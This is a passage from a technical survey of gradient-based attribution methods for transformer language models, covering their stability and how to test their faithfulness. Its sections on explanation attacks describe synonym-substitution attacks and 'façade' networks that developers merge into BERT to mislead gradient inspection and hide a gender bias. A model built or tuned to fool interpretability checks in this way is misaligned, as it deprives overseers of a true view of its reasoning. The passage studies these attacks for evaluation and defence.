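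Attention needs its own rule because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the text. For a product ab, gradient times input credits each factor with ab, which adds up to 2ab, so a rule that preserves the total has to divide the credit between the factors. The method began with image classifiers, and *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers to score attention heads. Other early versions applied the special rules only inside attention and left out the feed-forward blocks.

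Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks that compute the same function can receive different relevance scores. This is a flaw if the explanation should depend only on the function, but less of one if we want to know how a particular network reached its answer.

Relevance scores also can't always match the effects of removing single tokens. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines this disagreement. In the "not good" example, those effects add up to −3, but relevance scores must add up to the output, −1. Some disagreement is therefore unavoidable when tokens interact, and it doesn't by itself show that the relevance scores are wrong.

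### Comparisons on larger language models

SmoothGrad did worse than integrated gradients when Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, used attributions to steer Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 50 examples, the researchers found the three tokens that most favoured a good answer over a bad one, and the three that most favoured the bad answer. They replaced each group with a baseline, recorded how the model's internal vectors changed, and extracted a common direction from those changes. They then added this direction to the model's internal vectors as it answered new questions. The table gives accuracy on tests of truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity (Toxigen) and keeping to a given context (FaithEval).

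| How the tokens were chosen | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.2% | 48.1% | 68.0% | 50.1% |
| At random | 38.5% | 52.7% | 67.3% | 52.8% |
| Plain gradient | 41.7% | 55.3% | 69.1% | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 45.1% | 58.3% | 71.1% | 58.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.4% | 60.9% | 70.9% | 59.8% |

Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, the two averaging methods, both beat the plain gradient on every task. Integrated gradients led SmoothGrad by 1.6 points on average, though SmoothGrad was slightly ahead on FaithEval. This is evidence that the selected tokens were useful for steering, but it doesn't show that either method accurately measures what each token contributed to a particular answer.

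Removing tokens gave a less favourable result for averaging. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, compared integrated gradients with several methods that need only one backward pass. Let y be the final vector from which the model computes its logits, and J_t the matrix of derivatives of y with respect to the embedding of token t. They score the token by

‖vᵀJ_t‖

which is the most that a small step of unit length in the embedding can move y along a direction v, to first order. They consider three directions:

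- The semantic scope uses the unembedding vector of one chosen word, which gives the gradient norm of that word's logit.
- The Fisher scope uses the direction in which a small change to y alters the distribution over all next tokens the most.
- The temperature scope uses the direction of y itself. Lengthening y multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so this measures the token's influence on the model's confidence.

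They replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% or 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. The table gives the average fall on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word depends on distant context.

| Model | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input | Semantic | Temperature | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
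| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.71 | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.86 | 1.77 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 1.56 | 1.64 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.55 | 1.41 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.81 |

Across these passages and a German-to-English translation task, the plain gradient norm did better than integrated gradients in seven of twelve comparisons, even though integrated gradients averaged 20 gradients. Gradient times input also scored higher than integrated gradients in Ghasemi Madani and colleagues' averages. The large advantage of averaging in BERT-sized classifiers therefore doesn't carry over reliably to these models. Baselines and step counts may explain part of the difference, since most of these larger models have no mask token and 20 steps can be too few with a zero baseline.

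The best of the three scopes significantly outperformed the best other method in ten of the twelve comparisons. Picking the best of three after seeing the results favours the scopes, and several of the leads are small. The Fisher and temperature scopes did well without using the target word as an input, although the test measures that word's probability. Liu and colleagues infer that the tokens that affect the whole distribution are usually the ones the likely predictions depend on. The clear exception was Gemma 3 4B on translation, where integrated gradients scored 1.34 and the best scope 1.20. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemma's alternation between local and global attention may be responsible, but they have not tested this.

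## How easily do explanations change, and can their stability be guaranteed?

An attribution is hard to trust if replacing a word with a synonym rearranges the scores while the prediction stays the same. Attackers can often find such replacements, and developers can build models whose gradients give misleading explanations. Most available guarantees for text apply to the prediction, not the attribution scores.

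### Measuring the change

Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, apply the idea of a Lipschitz constant to explanations. For a text s, they define

k(s) = max (distance between the attributions for s′ and s) / (distance between the texts s′ and s)

where the maximum runs over nearby texts s′ with the same predicted label. A large k means that a small edit can rearrange the explanation. The attribution distance is (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the two lists of scores, so it is 0 for identical lists and ½ for unrelated ones. One measure of text distance is 1 minus a semantic similarity score from a model that turns sentences into vectors. Others count new grammatical errors or measure how much less probable the edited text is to GPT-2.

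Two altered versions of a news item about Intel's wi-fi chips show why the text distance matters. One replaces "introduce a chip" with "launch a specification", and the other uses the phrase "nouveau wi-fi chips". Their attributions both correlate weakly with the original's, at 0.27 and 0.28. But the first version has a similarity of 0.98 to the original text and the second only 0.91, so k is 20 for the first and 4 for the second.

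When edits are small, a small error in the similarity score changes k a lot. If the two attributions are unrelated, for example, k is 25 at a similarity of 0.98 and 17 at 0.97. An attack gives only a lower bound on k, because nobody can check every nearby text and a better attack might find an edit that gives a higher k.

### Attacks and ordinary noise

In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) introduced an attack that needs only a model's predictions and explanations. It ranks the words by how much the attribution changes when a zero vector replaces each one. In that order, it tries up to 15 near-synonyms for each word, skipping common words such as "the", and keeps the synonym that changes the attribution most without changing the label.

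The experiments covered six kinds of classifier, including BERT and RoBERTa, and five datasets, with up to 40% of the words replaced. For gradient scores, integrated gradients and attention weights, the attack lowered the correlation between the explanations before and after the edits more than random synonyms did. In a film review, replacing "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage" reduced the correlation for integrated gradients to 0.18. Edits designed for one model and explanation method also changed the explanations from others. Even a fixed list of replacements, such as "cinematographic" for "movie", had some effect without any access to the model.

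*Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues, 2022) compared four kinds of edit in attacks on integrated gradients for RoBERTa, using 872 sentences from film reviews. An attack succeeded if the label stayed the same and the similarity between the old and new scores fell below a threshold.

| Edit | Average number of words changed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
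| Misspelling | 1.8 | 86.0% |
| Synonym | 1.6 | 67.1% |
| Different form of the same word | 2.0 | 39.5% |
| Deletion | 3.0 | 32.1% |

The comparison favours misspellings over deletions because the misspelling attack targeted the highest-scoring words, while the deletion attack removed the lowest-scoring ones.

Ordinary noise changes explanations much less. Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, applied seven kinds of change to texts for five models with fewer than a billion parameters and compared each explanation with the one for the original text. Synonyms and keyboard typos had little effect on the explanations, whereas replacing words with a mask token changed them drastically. Synonyms may have had little effect partly because some words had no suitable synonym and were left unchanged.

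These results are compatible with the attacks, because an attacker searches for the most damaging synonym at each position, while ordinary noise is one random draw. An explanation can therefore be stable on average and still have a large k.

Which method was most stable depended on the model. Integrated gradients was the most stable for BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, but SmoothGrad was more stable than integrated gradients for GPT-2 and OPT.

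### Is the explanation wrong, or did the model change its reasons?

Ivankay and colleagues take the success of their attacks as evidence that the explanations are unfaithful. This assumes that when a model gives two similar texts the same label, it does so for the same reasons, which may not be true. In the first altered version of the Intel item, the probability of the label "Sci/Tech" rose from 0.78 to 0.95, so the model's evidence had changed. In another example, the attack replaced "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton" in a story about a military base. The label stayed the same, but the model may not use the two names in the same way.

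Masking is a clearer case. If a model relied on a word and a mask removes it, a faithful explanation has to change.

Marjanović and colleagues argue that unstable explanations can be a useful warning about the model. When they rewrote words with digits and symbols, such as "@r7ful" for "artful", BERT's accuracy fell steeply but its uncertainty barely rose. Attributions from several methods were less stable under this change than when they substituted synonyms. A researcher can't measure the loss of accuracy on new texts without labels, but can still see how much the attributions change.

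An explanation can also change greatly when the model's behaviour barely changes. Suppose a classifier's score is the larger of two words' contributions, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.99. The gradient is (1, 0), so the first word gets all the credit. If an edit raises x₂ to 1.01, the gradient becomes (0, 1) and the second word gets all the credit, although the score has risen by only 0.01. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also shifts all the credit to the second word. The Shapley values change only slightly, from 0.505 and 0.495 to 0.500 and 0.510.

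Each gradient correctly describes the effect of very small changes at its own point, but it misleads about which word mattered, because either word alone would give almost the same score. Masking each word in both texts can distinguish such cases from a real change in how the model depends on the words. In this example, masking a single word lowers the score by at most 0.01 both before and after the edit, so the model's dependence on each word has hardly changed.

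Stability is not evidence of faithfulness, either. A method that always attributes the model's output entirely to the first word of a text would be perfectly stable under synonym swaps but almost always wrong.

### Models built to mislead

Wang and colleagues' BERT classifiers with misleading gradients produce explanations of roughly this kind. Each classifier adds the outputs of an ordinary classifier f and a smaller "façade" network g. Training pushes g to give every label the same probability, so that it doesn't affect the prediction, and to have large gradients at chosen tokens, such as the first word. This is possible because a function whose values hardly vary can still be steep, like the rapidly oscillating sine functions in earlier examples.

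To hide the façade, Wang and colleagues merged the two networks layer by layer. Each merged layer holds both sets of weights, with zeros where one network would otherwise feed into the other. The merged model is the size of BERT-large and runs on the standard BERT-large code. It classified sentiment with 92.8% accuracy, compared with 92.7% for the original classifier.

The table shows how often the first word received the highest score, before and after the merger. The gradient scores are the absolute values of gradient times input.

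| Task | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8.3% → 99.5% | 7.9% → 98.3% | 2.2% → 2.8% |
| Inference between sentences | 0.6% → 98.3% | 1.1% → 97.1% | 0.3% → 2.5% |
| Question answering | 0.5% → 49.0% | 0.4% → 62.7% | 5.6% → 5.6% |
| Surgeon or physician | 5.8% → 97.4% | 6.4% → 87.9% | 1.0% → 2.9% |

In the last task, the classifier reads a biography and decides whether the person is a surgeon or a physician. Wang and colleagues chose training data that gave it a strong gender bias, and showed that the façade could hide this bias from someone inspecting the gradients. The attacker here is the model's developer rather than an outsider who edits its input.

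Integrated gradients was harder to manipulate because its scores add up to the change in output between the baseline and the text. If the façade's output is nearly the same for both, its scores add up to almost nothing. But this protection is incomplete, since integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of cases when Wang and colleagues also trained the original sentiment classifier to have small gradients.

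Completeness also constrains only the sum of the attribution scores. The function 5(x₁ − x₂) is zero everywhere on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but adding it to a model raises the first score by 5 and lowers the second by 5. A façade that behaved like this near the path could distort the integrated gradients scores without changing the output at either end. This could happen even if the model with the façade agreed with the original on every text, as the earlier construction with polynomials showed.

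Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret pointed out that the gradients of a model's logits can be changed without a second network. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function c(x) to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. But it also adds ∇c(x) to the gradient of each logit, and ∇c(x) can be anything.

Suppose the gradient of the "positive" logit is (0.3, 0.4), as in the earlier example, and that of the "negative" logit is (−0.1, 0.2). Adding c(x) = −0.3x₁ − 0.4x₂ to both logits changes their gradients to (0, 0) and (−0.4, −0.2). The word now seems irrelevant to "positive", although the classifier gives the same probabilities for every input. In a language model, adding the same vector to every token's unembedding vector produces such a shift.

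This shift can also distort integrated gradients of a single logit. The problem can arise without a dishonest developer, because the usual training loss depends only on probabilities and so does not determine c(x). A simple remedy is to explain a log-probability or the difference between two logits, since the shift cancels in both. In the example, the gradient of the difference is (0.4, 0.2) before and after the shift. This remedy doesn't help against a façade network, which adds a different function to each logit.

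### Guaranteeing that a selection of tokens is enough

Stability can also be tested without gradients, by checking the model's prediction on masked texts. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) treats an explanation as a set of selected tokens, such as the quarter with the highest scores. The explanation is stable if the model's prediction from these tokens alone stays the same no matter which other tokens from the text are added. A weaker version, stability with radius r, requires this only when at most r tokens are added.

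An explanation for the sentence "The film was not only good but moving." might select just "good". A classifier may label "good" as positive but "not good" as negative. Adding "not" then changes the prediction, so the explanation isn't stable even with radius 1. The masking is part of the problem, because "not" has a different meaning without "only".

For a text of 40 tokens with 10 selected, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, sets of tokens to add. Xue and colleagues' method, MuS, avoids checking them by averaging the classifier's probabilities over randomly masked copies, each of which keeps any given token with probability λ. An added token is visible in only a fraction λ of the copies, so it changes the average probability of a label by at most λ. If the top label leads the runner-up by a margin m, its lead is safe for any number of additions below

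r = m / (2λ)

With λ = 1/8 and m = 0.9, r is 3.6, so the guarantee covers three added tokens. The reasoning is the same as in certificates based on masking, except that the change is a token added to the explanation instead of an attacker's edit.

The bound holds even if the masks for different tokens depend on one another, so MuS can replace random sampling with 64 fixed masks. In effect, it places the tokens at random points on a circle and moves a window covering a fraction λ of the circle through 64 positions. At each position, the mask keeps the tokens inside the window. Every token is visible in exactly a fraction λ of the masks, so 64 forward passes give the average without sampling error.

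The possible radii are small. A margin cannot exceed 1, so for any language model the radius is at most 1 when λ = 1/2, 2 when λ = 1/4 and 4 when λ = 1/8. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on masked texts and tested it on the sentiment of tweets. Stronger masking allowed larger radii but made the classifier less accurate. As with other smoothing certificates, the guarantee covers only the averaged classifier.

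### Soft stability

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, ask instead how often the prediction survives. Their stability rate τ is the probability that it stays the same when one adds a randomly chosen set of up to r tokens. To estimate τ, one draws N such sets and counts how many leave the prediction unchanged. The estimate is within ε of the true rate, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

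N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = δ = 0.1, this gives 150 samples. More precise estimates take many more, about 15,000 for ε = 0.01. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the model, the length of the text or r, so the radius can be as large as the number of unselected tokens. The method also works on the original classifier, without smoothing.

A high stability rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 30 tokens are unselected and adding one of them, "not", always reverses the prediction. Of the 4,526 possible sets of up to three unselected tokens, 436 contain "not", so the rate is still 90%. With a radius of 1, it is 97%.

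Jin and colleagues also use their samples to certify the stricter property that no addition changes the prediction. But even if all 150 samples agree, one can conclude only with 90% confidence that at most about 1.5% of the sets change it. If two particular tokens reverse the prediction only when both are present, 29 of the 4,526 sets reverse it, and 150 samples would miss all 29 of them 38% of the time. For short texts and small radii, one can check every set instead, which takes 466 forward passes for 30 unselected tokens and radius 2.

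Stability rates differed clearly between explanation methods on images but much less on tweets classified by RoBERTa, so this kind of stability is little help in choosing the best explanation for text.

Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing, with λ of at least 1/2, often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. According to their theory, this happens because smoothing multiplies the joint effect of k tokens by λᵏ, which weakens interactions between tokens more than the effects of single tokens. In the earlier example, a model outputs 1 for "good" and −1 for "not good". With λ = 1/2, the averaged outputs are 0.5 and 0, so adding "not" lowers the score by only 0.5 instead of 2. The explanation "good" is more stable because the smoothed model is worse at recognising negation.

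### Certificates for attention heads

Zhang and colleagues' certificates for attention heads guarantee that a given position keeps attending most to the same token under any change to the input embeddings within a small radius.

Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it's enough to show that no other score can overtake the highest one. In the first layer, without normalization, the difference between two scores is a quadratic polynomial in the changes to the embeddings, because attention multiplies a query by a key. The method bounds this difference by adding up the largest possible value of each term. For example, if another score minus the highest one is −1 + 0.4a + 0.3a², with a between −1 and 1, the difference cannot exceed −0.3, so that score cannot overtake the highest one. GPT-2 applies normalization before attention, which adds an error term to this bound.

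Earlier work on GPT-2 had labelled heads 1 and 10 in the first layer "duplicate-token heads" because they attend from a repeated word to its previous occurrence. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences with a repeated name. The table also includes head 6, which did not have this label.

| Head | Expected attention on original input | Certified at 0.0005 | Certified at 0.001 | Certified at 0.002 |
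|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 31 of 60 | 47% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |

Head 1 failed to show the expected pattern in 24 of the 60 sentences, so Zhang and colleagues overstate the case when they describe the gap between heads 1 and 10 as invisible when one inspects single inputs. The certificates still add information, because head 6 showed the pattern slightly less often than head 1, but its attention was certifiably stable far more often.

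A missing certificate doesn't prove that attention can change, since the bound may be too loose. Loose bounds seem to be a rare cause of missing certificates in GPT-2's first layer. In a broader test at a radius of 0.001, the method certified 70.2% of cases, and a search found no counterexample in 72.7%. The gap was wider in the second layer, where the figures were 47.9% and 78.1%. Results for deeper layers are also less certain because they rely on an error estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor, instead of a full proof.

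These radii are far too small to cover a token swap, if GPT-2's tokens are spaced at all like BERT-tiny's. Zhang and colleagues therefore also built a region containing five paraphrases of a sentence, all with the same number of tokens, and the mixtures between them. With the small radius, both first-layer heads of BERT-tiny passed every test, but over three paraphrase regions, the certificates held in 43% to 57% of cases for one head and 0% to 57% for the other.

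A head's attention can also be stable because it does not depend on the input. Zhang and colleagues trained a tiny two-head model to find repeated tokens. At a radius of 0.02, they certified one head's attention as stable in 97% of cases and the other's in 72%. Accuracy under attack stayed at 100% when the more stable head was removed, but fell to 90% when the other was removed.

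## How can one test whether a gradient explanation is right?

An explanation can stay the same under small edits and still be wrong, so its faithfulness must be tested separately. Nobody can look up which tokens a language model relied on, so researchers change the tokens with the highest scores and check whether the output changes more than when they change other tokens.

### Removing tokens from a five-token text

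Suppose a classifier gives "The film was good." a probability of 0.90 of being positive, and an attribution ranks "good" first among the five tokens. Let E be the set of top-ranked tokens, here just "good". ERASER, a benchmark from 2020, made two tests standard:

comprehensiveness = p(all tokens) − p(all tokens except E)

sufficiency = p(all tokens) − p(E alone)

If the classifier's probability falls from 0.90 for the full sentence to 0.55 for "The film was." and 0.85 for "good" alone, comprehensiveness is 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.05. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency both support the attribution.

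Suppose another attribution ranks "film" first. Removing it leaves "The was good.", and the probability falls to 0.70. The classifier may have relied on "film", or it may be less confident about a broken sentence unlike any in its training data, and the drop in probability doesn't show which. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) found in *F-Fidelity* that a version of these tests sometimes rated completely random explanations above explanations that matched the known right answer. The flaw affects much of the evidence in earlier sections, since Enguehard, Liu and others compared gradient methods by removing tokens or replacing them with zero vectors.

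Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how improbable such texts are under two versions of Gemma 2B, one tuned to follow instructions and one fine-tuned to classify film reviews. They counted a text as out of distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of 200 original sentences. The ranges cover three attribution methods for choosing the tokens.

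| Treatment of the top tokens | Instruction-tuned | Fine-tuned on reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced with an unknown-word token | 97–100% | 1–2% |
| Replaced with a mask token | 93–99% | 0–1% |
| Hidden from attention | 63–81% | 0% |
| Deleted | 20–81% | 0–2% |
| Rewritten by a language model | 1–11% | 0–2% |

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuned models handle damaged text well. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language a model needs to detect such damage. The low figures in the last column may therefore mean only that the model no longer detects the damage, and its answers may still be unreliable.

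### Retraining after removal

One repair is to retrain the model on masked text, as Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) do in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. They mask the highest-scoring tokens throughout a dataset, then measure the retrained model's accuracy. If the tokens mattered, accuracy should fall further than after masking random tokens. The method, Recursive ROAR, then computes new attributions and masks more tokens. Repeating these steps deals with redundancy. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", the model can still get the same information from one when the other is masked. Across eight datasets, with LSTMs and RoBERTa, the faithfulness of the four importance measures depended on both the model and the task.

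However, retraining can leak the label through the positions of the masked words. Suppose an attribution method tends to pick words near the start of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones. The retrained model can then predict the label from the mask positions, so its accuracy stays high and the method looks unfaithful even if the masked words mattered.

To avoid this, Zheng and colleagues fine-tune the model only once, on random masks that cover up to a fraction β of the input, and never remove more than that during the test. With β = 0.1 and a text of 100 tokens, an explanation of 20 tokens loses at most 10, chosen at random. They checked the method by adding more and more noise to an explanation, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. On images, time series and text, the method recovered this ranking better than earlier tests did.

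Both approaches still test a different model from the original, and the new model may use words that the original ignored. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) argue in *ICE* that fine-tuning therefore can't show whether an explanation is faithful to the model people use.

### Filling the holes with text

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh keep the model unchanged and edit the text. They mask the 10% of tokens that the attribution ranks highest and ask a second language model, the editor, to fill the gaps so that the label changes. If the label stays the same, they mask another 10%, up to a limit of 50%. A good attribution should rank the decisive words near the top, so a lower percentage of masked tokens is better. The table gives the average percentage for each dataset of 200 texts, averaged here over three editors.

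| Method | Fine-tuned: SST-2 | Fine-tuned: IMDB | Fine-tuned: AG-News | Instruct: SST-2 | Instruct: IMDB | Instruct: AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 30.6 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
| Gradient times input | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
| Occlusion | 35.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
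| Random | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.1 |

With the fine-tuned model, the gradient norm was clearly best on film reviews but had no lead on news. With the instruction-tuned model, occlusion was best on SST-2 by a small margin, gradient times input was best on IMDB, and no method in the table beat random choice on news.

Integrated gradients did no better than random choice in five of the six columns, but the experiment used only five steps from a zero baseline. In the earlier example with normalization, five steps recovered 11% of the change in output, so the settings may explain the poor result.

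For the instruction-tuned model, the three editors ranked the methods similarly, while deletion, masking and the other crude treatments produced rankings that agreed poorly. Fluent text therefore makes the test more consistent, but it doesn't guarantee that the test measures what the model relied on. If an attribution highlights "was" in "The film was good.", the editor can replace it with "wasn't" and reverse the label, although "was" contributed little to the original prediction.

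One can also average over everything that might have stood in the gap. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, define a token's score as

log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

The denominator is the response's probability averaged over all possible replacements, each weighted by its probability under the model given the words on both sides. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to the replacement's probability given the preceding words, times the probability of the following words given the preceding words and the replacement. Suppose the last word of "The film was good." could be "good" (50%), "great" (20%) or "bad" (30%), and the response is "positive" with probability 0.90, 0.95 and 0.10 respectively. The average is 0.67, so "good" scores log(0.90/0.67) ≈ 0.30. A token scores close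 to zero when the context makes it almost certain, because other replacements then have little weight in the average. An exact calculation needs the response's probability for every entry in the vocabulary, which takes far more computation than a gradient.

### Planting the right answer

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) avoided removal by training models to rely on tokens chosen in advance. They invented new tokens and added training examples in which these tokens alone determined the label. In the simplest version, one token meant "positive" and another "negative". In the second, a token affected the label only if another specific token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label.

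They then checked that the models had learned these shortcuts. On test texts whose label depended on the planted tokens, the models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained without the shortcuts scored 50%. A faithful attribution should therefore rank the planted tokens at the top. The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked there, averaged over two sets of film reviews and one of toxic comments. LIME, the last method, fits a linear model to the outputs for many randomly masked copies of the text.

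| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: with companion | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: with companion | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

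The gradient norm was the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM. On two-token shortcuts in the LSTM, it typically found only one of the two tokens.

Small choices in how a method was applied mattered as much as the choice of method. Taking the mean of the gradient's coordinates instead of its norm cut the score for BERT to about 0.4. On one ordered-pair task, integrated gradients scored 0.14 with a padding baseline and 0.71 with a mask baseline. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

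Gradient norm ranked tokens the same way whether Bastings and colleagues explained the logit f or the probability σ(f), where σ is the sigmoid. By the chain rule, the gradient of σ(f) is σ′(f) · ∇f, and σ′(f) is the same number for every token in a text, so the ranking can't change. Saturation in the final sigmoid is therefore harmless to gradient norm if only the ranking matters. The rankings from integrated gradients did change, because it averages gradients over points where σ′(f) differs.

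This is the most direct evidence that a plain gradient can find what a text model relies on. But it comes from two older kinds of classifier, each trained once, and from tokens that determine the label on their own. In a real review, the evidence is spread over many words, and nobody knows the correct ranking of those words by importance.

### Keeping the same amount of text

A removal test can also favour a method for reasons unrelated to how it ranks tokens. In one pair of tests, each token's score sets the probability that its embedding is kept, and the other embeddings are set to zero, so a method that gives high scores overall keeps more of the text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept an average of 80 tokens of a film review, while integrated gradients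 kept 18. Random scores therefore did better on sufficiency, with 0.132 against 0.089.

The correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of the text. For two tokens with scores of 0.81 and 0.25, the expected share is 53%. With α = ½, the scores become 0.9 and 0.5, which raises the expected share to 70% without changing the tokens' ranking.

After this correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, averaged over five datasets. The plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients were almost tied, scoring between 0.500 and 0.504 for one model and between 0.458 and 0.467 for the other.

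On comprehensiveness, none of the three beat random scores on average for one of the models. All three did for the other model, where Huang and Chan's method, which combines gradients with attention, had the highest average. But that average depends heavily on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where scores reached 2.4, while no score exceeded 0.82 elsewhere. Without BoolQ, raw attention averages 0.57 and their method 0.55.

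Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or whether the attributions rank the top tokens wrongly. Their test still uses zeroed embeddings, which no text produces.

### Does the explanation beat a random one?

Basu and Chakraborty compare explanations with random choice. They keep the 20% of tokens that the explanation ranks highest, measure how much of the prediction remains, and repeat this with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so 50% is chance. They either delete the other tokens or replace them with tokens from other texts. Replacement preserves the length but produces unnatural text, such as "gorgeous a seductive an" in their example.

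The experiments tested seven language models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four tasks. With deletion, gradient explanations had a win rate below 50% in 14 of 28 combinations of model and task, compared with 4 of 28 for attention weights. Some of these rates, such as 49.6%, are too close to chance to count as failures, but others are clearly below 50%. In a sentence with the words "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient explanation for Llama 3.1 8B ranked "a" highest and beat none of the random sets.

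The results varied widely between models. On e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the gradient's win rate was 97.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 29.5% for GPT-2. The ranking of the two methods was more consistent, and the gradient beat attention in only 3 of the 28 combinations.

The ranking of explanation methods can reverse when the test replaces tokens instead of deleting them. For Llama 3.2 3B on e-SNLI, attention and the gradient had similar win rates with deletion, 86.4% and 83.7%. With replacement, attention fell to 42.6% while the gradient stayed at 83.4%. In five of all 28 combinations (18%), switching from deletion to replacement moved attention's win rate across 55%, the threshold for positive evidence.

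The ranking of explanation methods can also reverse between two sets of film reviews. For BERT on the short sentences of SST-2, integrated gradients had a higher sufficiency score than the plain gradient, 0.49 against 0.39 (here higher is better). On the long reviews of IMDB, integrated gradients scored lower, 0.15 against 0.52. The gradient's win rate for GPT-2 also varied with the wording of the e-SNLI question, and was 14.7%, 24.0% and 68.6% for three wordings. GPT-2 answered only about a third of these questions correctly, which is chance level for three labels, so there may have been little reasoning to explain.

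In three of the models, win rates did not detectably correlate with how well the chosen tokens matched those that people had marked as relevant. Agreement with human labels, reported in earlier sections for LAFA and certified radii, is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is faithful.

### What some attributions cannot tell us

Better tests can't rescue an attribution from a question it doesn't answer. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of attributions gives no guaranteed information about how a model behaves near an input. The theorem makes three assumptions:

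- The method has the completeness property described earlier and is also linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, satisfy both conditions.
- At least part of the baseline, which can be one input or a whole set of them, lies outside the neighbourhood in question.
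- The class of possible models is rich enough to include both of the behaviours one wants to tell apart, combined with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

A rule might use the score to decide between two behaviours, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". In the worst case over the possible models, any such rule's success rates for the two behaviours add up to at most 100%, which is no better than a coin toss.

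An example with one feature shows why. Let the input be 2 and the baseline 0. By completeness, the score is f(2) − f(0). The first model stays at −1 from 0 to 1, then rises to 0 at 2. The second climbs from −1 at 0 to 1 at 1, then falls to 0 at 2. Both get a score of 1, but the first is rising near the input and the second is falling. The score depends only on the function's values at the two end points, so we can choose any behaviour near the input and adjust the rest of the function to produce any score.

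The theorem is stated for continuous features, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that the proof also works for discrete features with more than a few values. For example, in text, suppose the baseline replaces only the token "good" with a mask. The integrated gradients score for "good" is then the output with "good" minus the output with the mask, which doesn't determine how the output would change if "fine" replaced "good".

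The theorem describes the worst case, and training might tend to produce models for which the scores are informative. But in experiments on eight datasets, none of which contained text, integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that it is unsurprising if simple scores fail to describe very complicated functions, and proves that they also fail for simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features together. For text, that could mean one score for "not good" instead of separate scores for "not" and "good".

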